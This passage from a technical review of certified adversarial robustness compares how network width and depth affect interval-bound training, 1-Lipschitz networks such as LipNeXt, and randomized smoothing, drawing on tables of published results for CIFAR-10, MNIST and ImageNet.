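ReLUs raise tightness a little, by a factor of √2 when the layer is wide, because about half the neurons are off at any input, which halves the number of paths. At width 500, tightness is then about 0.079. In simulations, Mao and colleagues measured a factor of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, both close to √2.

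Depth does far more damage. If a linear network has L layers and its narrowest hidden layer has width w, then

τ ≤ τ(w)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is half the number of layers, rounded down. For six layers of width 500, τ is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. A two-layer network would need roughly 50 million hidden neurons to be that loose. Doubling the width of every layer in the six-layer network lowers the limit by a factor of 2.8, while adding two more layers of width 500 lowers it by a factor of 18. Measurements on untrained variants of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern, both with ReLUs and without.

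Rescaling the initial weights cannot fix this, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes the exact range and the IBP range by the same factor, which leaves τ unchanged. The initialization now standard in certified training keeps the IBP ranges about the same size from layer to layer. This stops them from exploding early in training but does not change τ.

### How IBP training raises tightness

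The loss in IBP training depends on the IBP range of the logits. Training can shrink this range without shrinking the exact range by reducing cancellation between paths, for instance by weakening paths whose sign disagrees with the rest. This makes the network easier to certify and raises τ.

Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks. They define the extra loss from the perturbation as the IBP loss at radius ε minus the loss at radius zero. A small gradient step that reduces this extra loss does not reduce tightness if two conditions hold. All pairs of inputs and outputs must have the same tightness, and the exact sensitivities of the outputs must respond much less to changes in the weights than IBP's estimates of them do. The second condition is strict. If some output can move by 10 when every input moves by 1, the exact sensitivities must change less than 5% as fast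 as IBP's estimates, in relative terms. Real networks may well violate these conditions, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

In those experiments, the tightness τ of a three-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with IBP rose with the training radius, reaching 0.98. Training against PGD attacks hardly changed τ.

A network with high tightness has few cancellations, so it can represent fewer functions. The table below is for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and includes two methods that use IBP more sparingly. SABR uses an attack to pick a small box inside the perturbation ball and applies IBP only to that box. IBP-R trains on attacked images and adds a penalty, based on IBP bounds, that keeps a later verifier's approximations of the neurons tight. The accuracies for IBP-R come from earlier published work.

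| Radius | Method | Tightness | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not measured |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3% | not measured |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
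| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, networks with tighter bounds have lower ordinary accuracy. At 2/255, they also have lower certified accuracy, and IBP-R has the highest, although its bounds are about 30 times too wide. A strong verifier can make up for much of that looseness after training. At 8/255, the weak penalty in IBP-R is no longer enough, and the two networks with the tightest bounds have the highest certified accuracy.

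In a further experiment, shrinking the side of SABR's box from the full width of the ball to 40% of it lowered tightness to below 0.5 and raised both ordinary and certified accuracy. Tightness depended mainly on the size of the box that went through IBP, rather than on the radius the network was meant to withstand. A good architecture for certified training therefore needs as little of this regularization as possible to reach a provable result, and width and depth affect how much it needs.

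### Why a narrow layer hurts

Photographs contain thousands of pixel values but vary in far fewer independent ways, so a network can pass them through a narrow layer without losing much information. The same layer can work much less well for the boxes used in interval-based training.

If three inputs always sum to zero in the data, two numbers are enough to recover all three, so a linear layer with two neurons can store every data point and the next layer can reconstruct it perfectly. But if each input can vary independently by up to ε, the reconstruction of the first input, (2x₁ − x₂ − x₃)/3, can move by up to 4ε/3. Even the smallest box that contains all possible reconstructions is therefore a third wider than the original input box.

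IBP does worse because it bounds the two neurons separately. If the neurons compute (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃)/√6, the IBP radius for the first two outputs is 5ε/3. With three neurons, the layer could copy the inputs, and the radius would stay at ε.

Mao and colleagues prove a general version for data that fill a randomly oriented k-dimensional subspace of a much larger input space. A layer with k neurons reconstructs every point exactly, but the radius of the exact box grows by a factor of about √(2k/π), and the radius of the IBP box by about 2k/π. For k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. Only a layer as wide as the input can always avoid this growth.

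The theorem uses reconstruction as a proxy for performance, but a classifier does not need to preserve every detail of its input, so the theorem does not give a minimum width for a real task. It does explain why a network that is more than wide enough for ordinary accuracy can be too narrow for certification by IBP.

### Depth and width on the training data

Most work in this area uses one architecture, CNN7. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) calls it the de facto standard. It has five convolutional layers, with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 channels, followed by a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and the output layer. Apart from batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer, this is the network that Gowal and colleagues called "large". Most of its 17 million parameters are in the first fully connected layer.

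Mao and colleagues varied a network's depth and width separately, using plain interval bound propagation (IBP) training on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. They measured certified accuracy on the training images, using IBP as the verifier too. The results therefore show how well each network could fit its training objective, not how well it would do on new images.

To test depth, Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers. Certified accuracy peaked at seven layers and then dropped, even though a deeper network has more capacity and should fit the training data at least as well. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose. They interpret the rise as a sign of stronger regularization, because a deep network's IBP bounds start out so loose that training has to remove many cancellations before IBP can certify anything, and the resulting network fits the data less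 well.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish the cause. Deeper networks can also be harder to optimise for reasons unrelated to tightness. The peak at seven layers comes from one dataset at one radius, so the best depth could differ for other datasets or radii.

In the width experiments, the networks ranged from half to 16 times the usual width of CNN7. Certified accuracy rose with each increase in width, though by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness gradually declined. The gradual decline matches the theory, in which extra width loosens an untrained network far more slowly than extra depth does. A wider network has more capacity, and training has to give up less of it to make the bounds usable.

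Other theoretical work also favours width. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. They also cite a proof that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function to arbitrary precision while remaining certifiable by IBP, so the sign restrictions do not rule out any such function if the network is large enough.

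### Wider networks on new images

The next table gives certified accuracy for CNN7 at its usual width and for a wider version, which is four times as wide on MNIST and twice as wide on the other datasets. TinyImageNet is a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. Mao and colleagues used a complete verifier with a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Usual width | Wider |
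|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10% | 98.23% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20% | 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26% | 93.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
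| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

Widening the network raised certified accuracy in ten of the eleven cases, and ordinary accuracy rose or held steady in all but one (SABR on MNIST at 0.3, where it fell from 98.82% to 98.48%). Certified accuracy fell slightly for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although Mao and colleagues write that width improved it in all settings.

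Most of these gains are too small to trust on their own. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* repeats SABR training four times on the usual CNN7 and reports a 95% confidence interval of ±0.46 points for mean certified accuracy at 2/255, slightly more than the 0.44 points that SABR gained from doubling the width. At 8/255, SABR gained 0.83 points and reached 34.95%, but Kaulen and colleagues list an earlier published result of 35.13% for SABR at the usual width.

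The consistency of the results is better evidence. If width made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance of certified accuracy rising in at least ten of eleven independent comparisons. So extra width probably helps, but only slightly at this size.

IBP-R had the largest gain, 1.16 points, but with this method a larger network has not clearly achieved higher certified accuracy than a smaller one. The four-layer network described earlier had a published certified accuracy of 62.0% with IBP-R, about the same as the double-width CNN7 and more than a point above the standard CNN7. Four repeated runs of IBP-R on the standard CNN7 averaged 60.84%, so its lower figure was not just the result of an unlucky run. However, the experiments with the four-layer network used different code and settings, and its ordinary accuracy was two points lower than that of the wide CNN7.

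Mao and colleagues defend the size of the gains by noting that these gains match several years of progress in certified training. That comparison is weaker now, because they later found in *CTBENCH* that much of the apparent advantage of newer training methods disappears when the older ones are tuned as carefully. Tuning can also improve results more than added width does, as the results for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show.

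| Version of SABR | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual width, as first published | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| Double width | 79.89% | 63.28% |
| Usual width, tuned for *CTBENCH* | 77.86% | 63.61% |
| Usual width, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| Usual width, distilled from a robust teacher | 81.22% | 64.33% |

The last row is the mean of four runs from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, which uses an adversarially trained network of the same size to guide training. All three improved versions at the usual width have higher certified accuracy than the double-width network, and two of them are also more accurate on unperturbed images.

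However, Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using test results, as is common in this field. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the results were always worse, so some of the improvement in their row is an artefact. Tuning and width can also be combined. The table shows only that there are less demanding ways to improve a poorly tuned network than making it larger.

### Width in very small networks

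Even at half its usual width, CNN7 has around 8 million parameters, several times as many as the largest malware classifier in the 2025 verification competition. The experiments above therefore provide little evidence about networks that small.

Mao and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is more informative here. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers on MNIST, using IBP at radius 0.1. The parameter counts below are calculated from the layer sizes.

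| Neurons per layer | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130,000 | 85.70% | 67.71% | 0.871 |
| 200 | 360,000 | 88.42% | 73.77% | 0.857 |
| 400 | 1.1 million | 90.31% | 79.89% | 0.803 |

Each doubling of width added about six points of certified accuracy, and the gains did not shrink as width increased. But on the same dataset at the same radius, quadrupling the width of CNN7 added 0.13 points. A network with 100 neurons per layer has little capacity, and IBP training removes part of it. Extra neurons restore some of that capacity, and the network can then certify more images even with slightly looser bounds.

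The three networks are similar in size to the malware classifiers in the competition, so their results are the strongest evidence that widening a network of that size can yield more guarantees.

This is still a single experiment on digits, and six hidden layers may be a poor choice for such narrow networks. Ordinary accuracy was below 91%, on a task where CNN7 reaches nearly 99% with the same training method. A shallower network or a convolutional one might do better with the same number of parameters, but the experiment varied only width.

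### What later results change

The preference for moderate depth has held up better than the preference for extra width. Kaulen and colleagues tested both in 2026, using a less arbitrary comparison than earlier work. Any certified-training method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of results depends on the balance the researcher chose. They therefore looked for each network's Pareto front, the set of versions that no other version beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

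They searched for these fronts on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using networks with five, seven and nine layers and three widths of the seven-layer network. They tuned the training settings for each network. Separate tuning matters because settings that suit one width may not suit another, as Wu and colleagues found for adversarial training.

The wide CNN7 offered very good trade-offs across the whole range but did not dominate. With SABR, the standard CNN7 made up more than half of the combined front and was especially common where certified accuracy was highest. With MTL-IBP, three standard CNN7 networks and one five-layer network were on the front. One five-layer network was also on the front for CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter linear bounds to IBP, and one standard CNN7 was on the front for plain IBP. Kaulen and colleagues mention no nine-layer or narrow network on any front.

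The five-layer network has only about 4 million parameters, an eighth as many as the wide CNN7. It did not often perform best, but its results show that a much smaller network can offer a competitive trade-off with suitable settings.

Kaulen and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and warn that it may favour small networks. They limited the verifier to 300 seconds per image instead of the usual 1,000, and it may need more time for a wide network. The effect could be minor, since cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the fronts unchanged for the standard CNN7 on CIFAR-10, but they report no such test for the wide version. Some of the differences between networks may also be noise, because the search trained each configuration only once and so favoured those that did well by chance.

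### Other bounds and other networks

The case against depth depends on IBP accumulating error from layer to layer, so it may not apply to training with other bounds. Tighter bounds used to give worse results, apparently because they make the loss surface rough and hard to optimise. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses this by smoothing the loss, and in many settings its method outperforms earlier ones on the same architecture. This may allow deeper certified networks to be trained than IBP does, but a gain on a fixed architecture does not show that depth would help. 1-Lipschitz networks avoid the accumulation of interval error.

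In other cases, interval bounds get worse with width as well as depth. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. A verifier must bound the outputs of such a network over a range of inputs and a range of weights at once. Their method samples sets of likely weights, encloses each set in a box, and passes it through the network together with the box of inputs.

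For each MNIST image, the researchers computed the certified radius and the smallest radius at which they could prove the network unsafe. The true limit of the network's robustness lies between the two, so the gap is the range of radii where the method can't prove the network safe or unsafe.

The gap widened with more neurons or layers. Extra layers require more propagation steps, each of which adds error, and extra weights make the bounds on the probabilities coarser. To keep the approximation error constant, the number of weight samples has to grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons.

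Most of the change came from the unsafe radius, which increased sharply with depth, while the safe radius stayed fairly stable. Wicker and colleagues were therefore much less able to prove that larger Bayesian networks were unsafe, but they could still certify them as safe at roughly the same radii.

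## Can very large networks be certified cheaply?

Interval bounds become looser with every layer, and complete verifiers can run out of time on large networks. 1-Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing avoid these problems, and researchers have applied both to networks with hundreds of millions of parameters or more. With both methods, the compute needed for a certificate grows only in proportion to the compute needed to run the network. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one run per image, while smoothing may need 100,000.

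The first method requires a special architecture, and the second certifies a vote over the network's predictions on noisy inputs rather than the network itself. The guarantees below use the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise, so they are not comparable with the ℓ∞ scores for IBP training.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L, with the ℓ2 norm measuring changes to both the input and the logits. If the input moves a distance r, the vector of logits moves at most Lr. The margin between two classes shrinks fastest when the winner's logit falls and the rival's rises by the same amount, which is Lr/√2 each. The margin then shrinks by √2·Lr. The prediction cannot change while this is less than the original margin, so

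certified radius = margin / (√2 · L),

where the margin is the gap between the two largest logits. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, build their tutorial on 1-Lipschitz networks around this result. With L = 1, certifying an image at radius 36/255 takes a margin of 0.2, and certifying it at radius 1 takes a margin of about 1.41. The network computes the logits anyway, so the certificate adds only a subtraction and a division to the cost of the prediction.

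A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless L is known, because rescaling the logits changes the margin and L by the same factor. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network is certified robust around the same image out to a distance of about 0.24.

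### Why orthogonal layers help

Every network made of affine layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is intractable for large networks. Multiplying the layers' own constants gives an upper bound and takes little computation. For an affine layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For a ReLU, it is 1. The product is usually far larger than the network's actual constant, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction as much as they can.

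For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. For ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 but the bound is 4¹⁰, or about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times smaller than the one the true constant would give.

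Dividing each layer by its spectral norm makes the product of the norms equal to 1, but each pair of layers then shrinks every vector to a quarter of its length. After ten pairs, two inputs that were a distance of 1 apart produce outputs about a millionth apart. The network is 1-Lipschitz, but its margins are too small to certify a useful radius.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. They satisfy WᵀW = I, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A stack of any number of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product bound, so depth doesn't loosen the bound as it does with IBP.

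The ReLU activation function never stretches a vector, but it sets negative values to zero, so the signal can shrink at each layer. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort small groups of values or take absolute values, which preserves the vector's length. Still, Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

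Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is the computationally demanding part. One approach adds a penalty for departing from orthogonality, which enforces it only approximately. Another computes an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters on every training pass. Both can be slow or imprecise in large networks. Methods that bound the whole network more accurately also scale poorly, because they rely on large semidefinite programs, a type of optimisation problem over matrices. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) replaces the single large constraint with smaller ones for each layer to reduce the computation.

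### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps its weights orthogonal by changing the training algorithm. Each update multiplies an orthogonal weight matrix by a second orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so the product is also orthogonal. Because the updates are small, a short series of matrix multiplications can approximate the second matrix well. Once per epoch, the algorithm replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

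The network consists of a stack of identical blocks. After adding a learned value for each position in the image, a block does the following:

1. It multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
2. It moves a quarter of the resulting channels by one position, with equal shares going up, down, left and right.
3. It reverses the multiplication by R, multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix and adds a bias.
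4. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest alone.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shift in step 2 takes the place of a convolution, since it is the only step that lets neighbouring positions interact. Hu and colleagues prove that, with a stride of one and edges that wrap around, a single-channel convolution preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. When they removed the shift from a CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

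The design makes large networks practical to train. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet. BRONet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. BRONet computes its convolutions with Fourier transforms, which need complex numbers and make poor use of low-precision hardware.

### Width and depth in LipNeXt

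Hu and colleagues varied network width and depth, using a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes and an ℓ2 radius of 1. The parameter count grows with depth and with the square of width, so each step in the table doubles the number of parameters.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
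| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 64 million | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each doubling of the parameter count through extra width added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less and less. Going from 8 layers to 16 added 2.3 points, going from 32 to 64 added 0.7, and going from 64 to 128 added nothing.

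In a third experiment, Hu and colleagues fixed the size at a billion parameters and varied the shape.

| Layers | Width | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

The 32-layer network did best, but the results for depth are less reliable than they look. The network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 appears in both tables, with a certified accuracy of 26.8% in the first and 28.9% in the second. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, going from 64 layers to 128 added two points, and extra depth was still helping. The discrepancy is also larger than the spread in the second table, so the advantage of 32 layers could be due to chance variation in training. Such variation is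 much less likely to explain the gain from width, which is over seven points.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 21.1% at radius 1 with one billion parameters and 22.4% with two billion. The best earlier result in the same comparison was 14.2%, from LiResNet, a residual network with 51 million parameters that estimates and penalises its Lipschitz constant during training. Much of that eight-point gain may come from the design or the training settings, since LiResNet classified only 18.8% of images correctly even without an attack. Doubling LipNeXt's size added 1.3 points.

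The advantage of size is even smaller at radius 36/255, where the largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, certified 41.2% of images without using synthetic training images. BRONet, with about a twentieth as many parameters, certified 37.6% when trained on ImageNet alone and 40.7% when its training data also included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

### Large networks that certify less

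Size doesn't compensate for poor design or poor training. On Tiny-ImageNet at radius 36/255, a 1.1-billion-parameter network built from 1-Lipschitz residual layers called SLL certified 23.2% of images, while the smallest LipNeXt certified 32.0% with 64 million parameters.

The type of layer probably explains only part of this gap. Hu and colleagues also list the BRONet paper's CIFAR-10 results for networks built from seven types of 1-Lipschitz layer, all trained with synthetic data and with 59 to 83 million parameters. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. The SLL network reached 76.8% with 83 million parameters, while an earlier one almost three times as large reached only 64.8% without synthetic data. Better training and more data therefore raised certified accuracy far more than the extra parameters did.

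LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results also show how much the effect of network size depends on data. The second-to-last column uses an intermediate radius.

| Network | Synthetic data | Without attack | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| AOL, 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
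| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic data, the larger LipNeXt is two points ahead at 36/255 but 2.6 points behind at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but less so on new ones. They attribute the overfitting to the dataset's small size.

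With synthetic data, the larger of the two LipNeXt networks is ahead at every radius, which supports this explanation. But there is no 64-million-parameter LipNeXt trained on synthetic data, so the original comparison can't be repeated with it. On CIFAR-100, the 256-million-parameter network beat the smaller one at all three radii, although its lead shrank from 2.8 points at 36/255 to 0.4 at 108/255. This complicates the explanation, because one might expect worse overfitting on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes.

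Another possibility is that the two networks balance accuracy and margin differently. A network trained for wide margins can have more images certified at a large radius but classify fewer correctly overall. For example, AOL, which rescales its weights to keep its layers nearly orthogonal, has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255 of any network trained without synthetic data, but its ordinary accuracy is about ten points lower than that of the smaller LipNeXt. The next section covers this pattern across other methods.

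Synthetic data raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 11.6 points at a perturbation radius of 108/255, while doubling the network's size afterwards added 0.9 points. More data also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy, so each further 5-point gain needs about twice as many images as the last.

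### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing works with a base classifier of any architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier is most likely to return for the noisy input.

Let p be the probability of the winning class, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns a probability of 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1, and 0.977 into about 2. Whatever the base classifier does, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit that the original input moves. In effect, the noise gives any classifier a known Lipschitz constant. The winning class cannot lose while p is above one half, which means while Φ⁻¹(p) is above zero, so the certified radius is

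R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

If the runner-up's probability is q, the certified radius is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p) when q = 1 − p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone. The worst case is a base classifier with a straight boundary perpendicular to the perturbation.

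The formula contains nothing about the number of layers or neurons, so the size of the base classifier affects the radius only through p. However, nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate has to come from sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies, typically 100, to guess the winning class.
2. Run it on many new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
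3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula. Otherwise, abstain.

If all 100,000 copies in step 2 produce the same class, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, even if the base classifier never changes its answer. With 10,000 samples the maximum is about 3.2σ, so cutting the computation by 90% lowers the maximum radius by only about a sixth.

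A larger σ raises the ceiling on the certified radius but makes the noisy images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to set σ for each input. The guarantee then holds only within the radius where both the prediction and the chosen σ provably stay the same. On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by a relative 20% over earlier methods that adapt the noise, with about 60% more computation.

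### Bigger base classifiers and denoisers

Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify a ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters, on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-resolution ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they compared smoothing with a bound-based training method that used a small residual network. Smoothing the same small architecture gave better results at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing a 110-layer network gave much better results at every radius.

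Their base classifiers had to learn to recognise noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) removed the need to retrain them by placing a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, then used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. Such models normally generate images by removing noise in many small steps, but here the model removes it in one. This is faster, and it avoids the false details that many steps can add, which sometimes change what the image appears to show.

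For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier, without training or fine-tuning either model. Using 10,000 samples per image, they reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved on this with a smaller classifier of 87 million parameters. Errors in the denoiser's noise estimate make its output images slightly unnatural, so they fine-tuned the classifier on the most damaging of these errors. Certified accuracy reached 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so these figures are uncertain by about nine points either way.

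In these systems, adapting the classifier to the denoiser seems to matter more than making it larger. Before fine-tuning, Hedayatnia and colleagues' classifier certified 54% of images at radius 1, about the same as the original system's classifier, which was more than three times as large. Fine-tuning then added ten points. In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, fine-tuning on denoised images narrowed the gap between a larger and a smaller network. Without it, an 87-million-parameter transformer certified 63.0% of images at radius 0.5, against 55.7% for a 36-million-parameter convolutional network. After fine-tuning, the figures were 65.5% and 63.8%, and at radius 1 the smaller network was slightly ahead, by 36.4% to 35.5%. The transformer was also trained on a large collection of other photographs, so even its initial lead may not have come from its size.

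The largest gains have come from pretrained models that 1-Lipschitz methods cannot use directly. Transformers rely on attention, which multiplies parts of the input by one another and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks. Smoothing needs only the base classifier's outputs, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends it to models that take both images and text.

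### The price of each guarantee

The next table compares results from both families on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1. The parameter counts for the last two systems include the denoiser.

| System | Parameters | Runs per certificate | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | 26 million | 100,000 | 57% | 37% |
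| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 857 million | 10,000 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuned classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 639 million | 10,000 | 79% | 64% |

At this radius, the largest LipNeXt certifies far fewer images than a smoothed ResNet-50 did in 2019. Its accuracy without an attack is also low. Training for this radius instead of 36/255 reduces that accuracy by 16 points, from 57.0%. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. The classifier in Carlini and colleagues' system is 88.6% accurate by itself, but 77.1% accurate with the noise needed for radius 1. Part of that system's lead over LipNeXt comes from pretraining on other data.

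In return, LipNeXt needs only one run per certificate. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on a single GPU, and most studies certify only a few hundred ImageNet images because certification takes so long. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 noisy images per second on an A100 GPU, so the 100,000 samples for one certificate take about two minutes.

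Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 samples, although it abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make abstention more likely with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network around each input. Its certificates therefore depend on how closely that approximation matches the network.

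Smoothing's guarantee is also probabilistic, and at the usual setting each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses and argue that reducing it would take many more samples. The formula suggests that the increase would be modest. If all 100,000 samples agree, lowering the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of samples restores it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the failure rate. Smoothing may therefore be usable in applications that can tolerate a tiny known risk, though not in those that need absolute certainty.

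The guarantee of a 1-Lipschitz network is deterministic in theory, but it depends on correct software. The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate of L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though many adversarial examples lay within that distance. LipNeXt avoids the power method but trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its certificates also depend on how closely the stored matrices match the orthogonal matrices in the proof.

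Both families are also limited by their use of the ℓ2 norm. For an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, a guarantee at ℓ2 radius 1 covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to about 0.66/255. An ℓ2 ball may also poorly describe the edits an attacker can make to a malicious file.

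## Does the better size depend on how large the perturbation is?

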